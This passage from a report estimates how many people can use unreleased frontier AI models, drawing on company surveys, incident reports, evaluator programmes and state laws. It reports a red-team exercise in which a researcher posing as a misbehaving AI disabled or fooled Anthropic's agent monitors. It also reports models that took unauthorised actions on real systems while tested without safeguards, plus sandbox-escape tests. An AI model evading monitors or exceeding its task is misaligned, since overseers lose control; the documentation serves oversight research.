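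Zhipu AI selected the most safeguards of the three. It reported analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity and monitoring suspicious outputs live. xAI selected only logging. The survey asked companies to select every safeguard they require, so xAI's answer suggests that it did not restrict helpful-only models. That is weaker evidence than an explicit "no", because a hurried respondent could leave a box empty.

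In December, two of the other four companies reported that they restricted helpful-only models, granting temporary access to staff who applied with a legitimate research need. One company chose none of the listed options and answered that its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm. One of the four had no formal requirements for broad internal use, while another required the same effort for it as for external release.

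Time limits on access make a large difference to the count. If 20 people may use a helpful-only model at any one time and each approval lasts a month, up to 240 different people could use it over a year. A company could truthfully report that 20 people have access, even though as many as 240 would have learned what the model does without its refusals.

Companies' answers to the question about outside testing indicate whether employees get access before that testing ends. In December, OpenAI answered that outside tests of its most capable public model finished after broad internal deployment, which means many of its teams were using the model while evaluators were still testing it. Of the other companies, one reported that outside tests had finished before broad deployment. Another had by then completed only the tests for three dangerous capabilities: situational awareness (a model's knowledge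 of its own circumstances), scheming and offensive hacking. The answers give the order of events but not the time between them, which could be a day or several months.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites companies to skip questions that are difficult or inconvenient. It also asks them not to share confidential information, because the institute publishes the answers. Competitors and regulators can read those answers, and companies would probably consider an exact number of users confidential, which limits what the survey can reveal.

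The questions did not ask for a number anyway. "Many teams" could mean ten teams or every team in the company, and the definition does not specify whether contractors who work in those teams count. The survey lists contractors, and vendors with access to company systems, as separate groups in its whistleblowing section, but its three questions about internal use refer only to teams and staff.

The answers are also a year old, and any of the companies may have tightened or relaxed its rules since then, now that they have models as capable as Mythos Preview internally. Five of nine companies answered the survey for the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, so xAI's most recent answers date from 2025.

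### Developers inside larger companies

"Within the company" has a fairly clear meaning for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are independent, but it is much vaguer for Google DeepMind, which is part of Google. If Google DeepMind reports that many teams have access to a model, those teams could all be in its own laboratories, or they could include Google engineers preparing the model for products. The survey's definition fits both cases. Google has so many more employees than Google DeepMind that this ambiguity could change an estimate of the number of users by tens of thousands.

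Meta's definition of internal deployment also shows only who may have access to a model under its policy, not who has it. The definition refers to "Meta personnel", which on a plain reading includes people at Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp who have no part in building AI. Meta could give a new model to its AI researchers alone or to every employee, and both would count as internal deployment.

xAI answered the 2025 surveys before it became part of SpaceX, so its answers could not cover SpaceX engineers. An employee of a rocket company might now be a colleague of the people who train xAI's models, with or without access to them. Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to Mowshowitz. If so, it is unclear who would decide whether a SpaceX employee should have access. Microsoft was not among the companies that the institute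 graded in 2025, so there are no comparable answers about its AI unit or the rest of its staff.

### The missing numbers

None of the statements about employees in these documents includes a headcount. Anthropic uses the terms "widely deployed", "heavily" and "small testing group". OpenAI restored access to a "limited group", and the survey asks about "many teams". Comparing companies using these terms is risky, because a limited group at a company with thousands of researchers could include more people than wide deployment at a small one.

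The companies could probably report how many people use their unreleased models. A company that logs internal use can count the accounts that sent a request to a given model in the past week, and Zhipu AI and xAI both reported keeping such logs for at least 30 days. Anthropic's monitoring distinguishes internal users from other traffic, so the company must have some record of who they are. Such a count would omit people who had permission but never used the model, and it would include intruders using somebody else's credentials, such as the contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

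Anthropic redacts passages from its public risk reports when they might help someone misuse a model or would reveal commercially sensitive information. In its April update on Mythos Preview, it said that technical employees in general could read the redacted text. Employees can therefore learn about an unreleased model without ever having used it.

Anthropic did publish a number for one group of users, the roughly 50,000 people on its human feedback platforms, while explaining a mistake.

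## Incident reports on contractors and data annotators

Developers' headcounts leave out annotators, and company documents on internal use rarely mention them. Most of the evidence on their numbers comes from journalists and incident reports. Anthropic explained in its August 2026 Risk Report that the mistake behind its figure was a safeguard that had been off for eleven months. The company also disclosed that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use.

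### How annotators come to use a model in training

Anthropic's training data comes from web crawling, the company's products, licensed data, text generated by its models and human annotation, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness. For human annotation, a developer usually describes the work and pays one or more vendors to find people who can do it. The vendors recruit, test and pay the workers, who then log in to the human feedback platform.

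In one common task, the worker writes a prompt, sees two answers, and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives the two answers scores a and b, and the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

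This has to happen repeatedly, because a reward model trained on one version's answers becomes less reliable as the main model changes. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described updating their models about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes a similar routine, with feedback arriving in weekly batches and annotators often choosing between answers from two variants of the model. Annotators on projects like these talk to snapshots that the public cannot use. They may not know it, because vendors often give projects code names and the platform may label the answers only A and B.

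Other annotators never use an unreleased model. Someone who writes example answers from scratch may see no model output at all, and someone who grades stored answers may be reading the output of a model already on sale. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the vendor Sama, to label violent and sexual passages for building a filter, a task that required only the passages. A developer's total number of annotators may therefore be much larger than the number who used its unreleased models.

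### Eleven months without the biological-weapons filters

In May 2025, Anthropic deployed its first models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons. These separate programs check conversations and stop the model from helping someone build such a weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, as Anthropic disclosed in section 4 of the August report.

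The Next Web gives the fullest account of the cause. A software flag meant only for internal use turned off blocking for this traffic. It also turned off logging, so flagged conversations were "not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A run of flagged conversations would normally have alerted reviewers, but these could be found only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who produced the period's 133 million exchanges. Anthropic writes that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the less demanding of its two chemical and biological scenarios, the production of known weapons rather than new ones. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 someone with such intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming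 role would have been enough.

The vast majority of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with a model, and the rest could only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic doesn't give a number for "vast majority", but if it means at least 80%, at least 40,000 people could write their own prompts. That number matters more than the total because only these people could ask about weapons directly and follow up.

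After finding the gap, Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message a person sent during the period for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
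| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff who read these 92 transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, where the information could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

The review is good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon during ordinary annotation work, since it covered the whole period instead of a sample. It is weaker evidence about red-teaming, the route Anthropic thought an attacker could have taken. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would not stand out. If 30 transcripts chosen at random from 378 contain no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain it, at the usual 95% confidence level.

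A careful person would also have been hard to catch with this search. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, describes Anthropic's reasons for keeping customer data for 30 days. One is that the requests involved in developing a bioweapon may each look harmless and become suspicious only when read together. If the review judged each transcript separately, it could have missed the same kind of pattern. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by grouping the transcripts by worker, but neither account mentions that it did.

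Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short and it believes that meaningful help with a bioweapon takes sustained interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that long use is more dangerous but doubts that short use is safe, because an attacker might be stuck on one step that a single good answer could solve. Short conversations can also add up to a lot of contact with the model. The average worker produced about 2,660 exchanges, so many people could have returned to the same subject over many short conversations.

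The most worrying part may be how long the mistake lasted. Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, nine months into the gap, and now concedes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic knew that it bought human feedback, but the report's list of ways its models could cause harm left out a group many times the size of its staff. The company has since raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

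### What the 50,000 figure counts

The figure is cumulative, so a chemist who worked for one week in June 2025 counts as much as someone who rated answers every day until April 2026.

The 50,000 figure is also an upper bound on the number of these workers who used unreleased models. None of the published accounts, by The Next Web, rud.is and Mowshowitz, breaks it down by model version, and the missing classifiers do not show which models were unreleased. The true number could be anywhere from a small fraction of 50,000 to nearly all of it.

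There are reasons to think it was large. Developers most need feedback on the model they are training. Anthropic released several models during the period, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it would nearly always have had a snapshot to test. But some projects collect general data that will be useful for any future model, and a released model works just as well for these.

The bound covers only this group and period, so it leaves out Anthropic's own employees and anyone who worked on its models only before May 2025 or joined after April 2026. It could also be too high or too low if Anthropic counted accounts rather than people, because a person who worked through two vendors would appear twice and a family sharing one login would appear once.

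The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much work the 50,000 people did. If an average exchange took three minutes, 133 million exchanges took 6.65 million hours, or about 133 hours per person, a little over three weeks of full-time work. Over eleven months of 160 working hours each, that equals about 3,800 full-time workers. The equivalent would be about 1,300 workers at one minute per exchange and about 12,600 at ten minutes. The number of people active in a typical week was probably higher than the full-time equivalent, because many annotators work part-time.

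Workers also vary widely around this average. Annotation platforms tend to have a small core of regulars and many people who try a few tasks and leave. If one tenth of the workers produced four fifths of the exchanges, those 5,000 people averaged about 21,000 each, and the other 45,000 averaged about 590. The regulars are a security concern because they learn the most about a model, and the short-term workers are a concern because they are the hardest to know anything about.

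### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

The access path had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for roughly two of them. Anthropic closed the path in April, so the contractors must have gained access to the model between mid-March and mid-April. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so the contractors may have had it before the public knew it existed.

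Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks. According to rud.is, they gained access through the vendor environment, not through the service that Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic learned of the problem only from a tip, without which the path might have stayed open much longer.

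The contractors' access had also changed. With an API key, a person can run the model as an agent or write software that sends requests automatically, which a feedback platform does not allow. Mythos Preview was running without the blocking biological classifiers at the time. The published accounts do not cover whether any of the contractors used it for hacking, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict the model.

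Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk to be low. Mowshowitz accepts this and would worry far more about distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them shows a real improvement in high-risk abilities. Over two weeks, that would be more than 700 transcripts a day, which is easy for a program but hard for a few people typing. A log review should therefore have distinguished curious contractors from a systematic attempt.

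The incident involved very few people, so it adds almost nothing to a count of users. But it is the only one of the two cases where someone broke the rules. In the other case, the 50,000 people were doing the work they had been hired for, and the failure was Anthropic's.

### Annotators at other developers

Anthropic discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The figures for other companies come from research papers and reporters, and cover different kinds of workers.

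OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Semafor reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, many in Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% of them labelled data, and the rest were programmers who wrote code examples and explained them.

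Google uses GlobalLogic, among other outsourcing companies. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's "super raters", who have specialist knowledge, had grown from 25 people in 2023 to nearly 2,000, mostly in the United States. They judged the answers of Google's Gemini models and its AI search summaries. Much of that work concerned products already in use, so the total is a poor guide to how many people saw an unreleased Gemini model.

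xAI built a large annotation team of its own instead of relying mainly on vendors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had laid off at least 500 of these workers in one night, leaving just over 1,000. Meta's Llama 2 paper gives the amount of feedback, more than a million comparisons, but not the number of people who supplied it.

| Developer | People | Who they were | Type of count |
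|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 50,000 | Vendor workers on feedback platforms, May 2025 to April 2026 | Cumulative |
| OpenAI | About 40 | Contractors for InstructGPT, 2022 | Project team |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 | Remote contractors hired in the six months to January 2023 | Cumulative |
| Google | Nearly 2,000 | GlobalLogic super raters, September 2025 | Point in time |
| xAI | About 1,500, then just over 1,000 | Its own annotation team, September 2025 | Point in time |

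These figures do not show that Anthropic uses more annotators than its rivals. Anthropic's total counts eleven months of arrivals across all its vendors, while the Google figure covers one category of worker at one supplier on one date. The OpenAI figures are more than three years old, and the industry has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI or Google could easily have a cumulative total in the tens of thousands.

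xAI differs from the other cases because its headcount includes the annotators on its own payroll. Anthropic's headcount excludes nearly all of its annotators, so the two companies' staff totals are not directly comparable.

### Vendors and their workforces

Vendors' own totals are even harder to use than the developers'. Mercor, which recruits specialists such as lawyers and doctors, announced in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, $1.5 million buys at most about 17,600 hours of work, or 35 minutes a day for each of 30,000 people. That is the equivalent of about 2,200 people working eight hours a day, so most of Mercor's contractors must have been working very little or not at all on a typical day.

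Turing, which began as a marketplace for software developers, has advertised a pool of about four million people. These are candidates, and only a tiny share of them could have been working on AI models at once. A vendor's advertised number may therefore count everyone who has signed up, those who have passed a test, or those who did paid work last month, and these counts can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

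Some vendors recruit under other names. Scale AI has used the platforms Remotasks and Outlier, and Surge AI recruits through a site called DataAnnotation. Workers may not know which vendor owns the platform or which developer is paying for the work. This protects the developer's plans to some extent, but it also means that a worker who notices a security problem may not know whom to tell.

Pay varies widely with place and skill. The Kenyan workers in Time's report took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. GlobalLogic paid general raters from $16 an hour and super raters from $21, according to the Guardian. Mercor's average pay was at least 40 times that of the Kenyan workers. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks. Workers there complained that the platform paid them late, less than promised or not at all. Someone whose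 pay is low and unreliable has less to lose by sharing an account or selling what they have seen, although most people in that position do neither.

Turnover is high because projects end abruptly. Wired reported that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Scale AI stopped working with about 500 contractors in July 2025, a month after Meta bought 49% of the company. Around that time, OpenAI and Google moved work away from Scale, one of their main suppliers, because a competitor now owned part of it.

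Annotators who lose a project often look for similar work elsewhere, and vendors commonly serve several developers at once. The same person might talk to one company's unreleased model in March and a rival's in May, and be counted in both companies' cumulative totals. Annotators could also carry information between competitors, though one worker could usually pass on only impressions of how a model behaves.

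### What vendor screening tests for

Vendors screen mainly for quality. The InstructGPT paper reports that OpenAI chose its 40 contractors by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, scoring their sample responses, and asking which sensitive subjects they felt able to judge. This is a sensible way to find good annotators, but it cannot detect a skilled person who wants access to the model for other reasons, such as a biologist with bad intentions.

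Inc. magazine reported in June 2025, citing internal documents, that Scale AI had struggled to keep unqualified workers off a Google project meant for experts. Scale disputed much of the account. The same month, Business Insider found that Scale had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open, some of them marked confidential. Neither report concerned the theft of a model, but a vendor that has trouble checking its workers' qualifications will probably have more trouble checking their motives.

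Developers could do more of the screening themselves. Half an hour of checks for each of Anthropic's 50,000 workers would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time employees for eleven months. Background checks at an assumed $50 each would have cost $2.5 million. Neither is a large expense for a company with Anthropic's revenue. However, the checks would be least reliable where public records are poor, and an applicant with no criminal record could pass them and then misuse the model.

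## Programmes that give outsiders early access

Annotators usually get access to an unreleased model through a vendor that hired them, and the developer may know little about them. Evaluators, government testers and partner companies get access under an agreement with the developer that sets what they may do with the model. This second kind of access is better documented in public, but most published figures count organisations, not people. The few that count people range from one researcher who spent three weeks inside a company to thousands of security specialists.

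### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March to find out whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving.

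METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company could block publication, and each saw a draft only a week before it. But until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without a public announcement. More than the four named companies may therefore have taken part, since another could have shared a model and then withdrawn. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, though that may refer to separate work.

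Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back. It asked about internal use, so it may have learned roughly how many employees use each model, but a company that considered the number confidential could have kept it out of the report.

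Around the same time, one METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

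### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often evaluated only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (snapshots from training) as well as release candidates.

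In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic started on 15 October with six people from METR. It gave them company hardware, a workspace, internal tools and about the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

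METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic itself decides what falls into these categories. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

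OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The table lists the placements at both companies for which a team size or duration is available.

| Evaluator and company | People | Access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, spring 2026 | One | Internal monitoring and security systems | Three weeks |
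| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Two | Internal monitoring system | Three weeks |
| METR at Anthropic | Six | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team | From October 2026 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Six weeks from early December 2026 |

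The numbers in the table add up to 15 people, or fewer if the same METR employee took part more than once. METR and Goodfire also have teams at OpenAI. If those two teams and Transluce's are each as large as Apollo's, the total is about 33.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and can sample the checkpoints from that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, so Goodfire's staff could reasonably be counted as contractors, although OpenAI calls them assessors.

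Goodfire's work is also hard to place on the scale of access levels. Studying a model's internals requires more access than sending it requests, but OpenAI can provide that access on its own computers without letting anyone copy the weights.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI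 has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits affect what the evaluators can learn, but they barely change the count of people with access. A member of Apollo's team who can run an unreleased model counts as one user, with or without Slack.

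Evaluators go through closer vetting than most annotators. OpenAI reviews each member of Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before the work starts. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. Anthropic does not pay METR either, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, as IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports. Companies do give METR model access and tokens, the units in which they charge for use.

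Honest evaluators can still have their credentials stolen. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for public models and ran up a large bill, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security.

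### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) get early access to models mainly through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes OpenAI as one of the first companies to sign. The US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in August 2024, cover major new models before and after release.

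The British testers, at least, have had deep access. In 2025, OpenAI gave them helpful-only versions of its models and prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released. In the summer of 2026, they ran Claude Mythos 5 as an agent without its cyber safeguards and, for one test, with internet access. Most annotators have less access than this, and many of a developer's own staff don't need as much.

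The UK institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30 advanced models. This suggests that at most a few hundred or so of its people have used any unreleased model, and the team for one model is probably much smaller. The US number is harder to estimate because several agencies are involved. A task force on national security testing, set up in November 2024, includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. Staff at any of them could take part in a test that a company would record as access for CAISI.

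A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the number of officials involved is unknown. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. During that period, the government tested the model and influenced which customers could use it.

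A 30-day window would give officials access later than the developer's own staff. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, officials could have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's employees. A window that counts back from the release date may never open for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

Officials who work on national security usually hold clearances, which involve deeper checks than an annotation vendor is likely to make.

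### Individual red-teamers

Developers also recruit individual red-teamers, and the published figures are headcounts. OpenAI's system cards report more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4 (March 2023), more than 100 for GPT-4o (2024), and more than 400 outside testers and experts for GPT-5 (August 2025). The GPT-5 group put in over 9,000 hours. Meta's Llama 2 paper reports more than 350 red-teamers, but that figure includes employees as well as contractors and vendors' staff.

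The GPT-4o card divides the red-teaming into four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. These add up to 170, so if the total number of testers was only a little over 100, some people probably took part in more than one phase. The largest phases had 65 people, roughly two thirds of a total of 100. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the red-teaming continued until late June, so some of the later testers may have joined when much of the model was already public.

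The GPT-5 figures work out at about 22 hours per red-teamer. The average annotator on Anthropic's platforms worked far longer, about 133 hours if each exchange took three minutes, but red-teamers spend their time looking for dangerous behaviour, often on versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's red-teaming network, launched in 2023, accepts members who can give as little as five hours a year. A developer can therefore have many approved red-teamers while only a few dozen have access to a model in any given week.

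Some of the 400 GPT-5 testers may also have worked for organisations counted elsewhere. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 in areas including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. It distinguishes this open-ended work, in which outside teams apply their own methods, from other kinds of testing. Adding the members of these teams to the 400 could count some people twice.

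### Customers, partners and cloud hosts

Anthropic runs the best-known partner programme, Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. At the launch in April 2026, Anthropic named 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to more than 50. Maintainers of open-source software could also apply.

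Partners can now get Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic contrasts it with Claude Fable 5, which customers use with safeguards in place. Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards, so it counts as unreleased under this report's definition even though paying organisations use it. Anthropic mentions these partners in its August account of its safety changes but doesn't say how many there are.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, verifies individuals as well as organisations. In April 2026 OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security-related requests. Only some members got that version at first, so its early users numbered in the thousands at most. Even so, this may be the largest group of named, individually checked people with access to any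 restricted model.

Other customers get new models shortly before launch. Companies often quote a few of them in the launch announcement, but the number quoted is a poor estimate of how many took part, because it counts only customers who praised the model and agreed to be quoted.

Cloud companies form a separate group. Glasswing participants can reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all three of which are also launch partners. Each of the three may have security engineers who use the model and other staff who keep it running for others. Those staff may never type a prompt, but the model's weights have to be on the host's computers for it to answer requests there. Encryption and access controls can keep nearly all of the host's employees from reaching the weights, but the number who still can is not public.

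### From organisations to people

The number of people with access can vary widely between organisations. METR counts as one evaluator at Anthropic, with six people. Accenture also counts as one and employs more than 700,000, though perhaps only a handful will work on the assessment. A Glasswing partner could give the model to three specialists or to its whole security department.

If the 50 or so Glasswing organisations each had 20 users, about 1,000 people would have access, and if each had 200, the total would be about 10,000, nearly twice Anthropic's headcount in September. Either number of users is plausible for a company the size of Apple or JPMorganChase, but less so for a small open-source project.

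API keys make it even harder to work out how many people have access from the number of organisations. Ten engineers can share a key, and the developer will see one customer account. A partner may also connect the model to a system that scans code automatically and sends a short list of flaws to staff who never use the model themselves. The developer would then see heavy traffic even though very few people had access. Counting keys or requests could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of people with access.

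The organisation totals also overlap. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and tests models from Google and Meta, so one METR employee could appear on several companies' lists. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, so government testing and independent evaluation are not entirely separate.

When a developer approves a company, it has usually checked the company's reputation and purpose, but it lets the company choose who uses the model. OpenAI's approval of individual assessors and its identity checks for Trusted Access are stricter, because they tie access to a particular person. A partner's own checks may be just as good, since a bank, for example, has strong reasons to screen its security staff, but the developer has to trust them.

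### What Anthropic asked of outside testers

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It did so after models being tested without those safeguards had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations and resumed them with the practices in place.

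By default, testers should run the model in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

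Before a run, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also check that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task. Every prompt should include instructions on which targets, actions and networks are off limits. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", since the second may turn out to be false. During the run, an automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person to any breach and end the exercise.

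Testers have to do much of this themselves, which favours organisations with their own engineers. Fewer people could also take part in a test if smaller groups cannot meet the practices, though Anthropic has not reported that any tester dropped out.

The practices cover the model and its surroundings. They do not limit how many of a tester's staff may use the model, or require background checks or a list of names. Keeping API keys out of the sandbox stops a model from taking them, but does not stop an employee from copying one. Anthropic is writing companion practices for organisations with access to Mythos 5. Rules about staff access would matter more there, because a partner company can have far more potential users than an evaluator with a team of six.

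## What companies must or should report about access

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require companies to report on how they use models internally. None of them requires companies to report how many people have access, and neither do Anthropic's practices for outside testers. Two groups of researchers have proposed that companies report this number and share much of the detail with regulators in confidence.

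### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

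Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the topics the framework must cover. Several concern insiders: how the company protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside it, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, and how it manages the risks of internal use. A company could cover all of these by describing its rules for granting access, without saying how many people have it.

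The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The public does not see them, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. A company that relied on limited access as a safeguard might include a headcount, but it does not have to, and outsiders would not know whether it had.

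### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments bring the act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No company has yet had to file a report under the act.

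The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly the same list of framework topics and the same quarterly summaries, which companies send to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Companies can use a different schedule only if the office agrees. The summaries are exempt from public-records law, and the office must limit access to authorized staff.

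Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three points of contact and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It does not include how many people can use the company's models.

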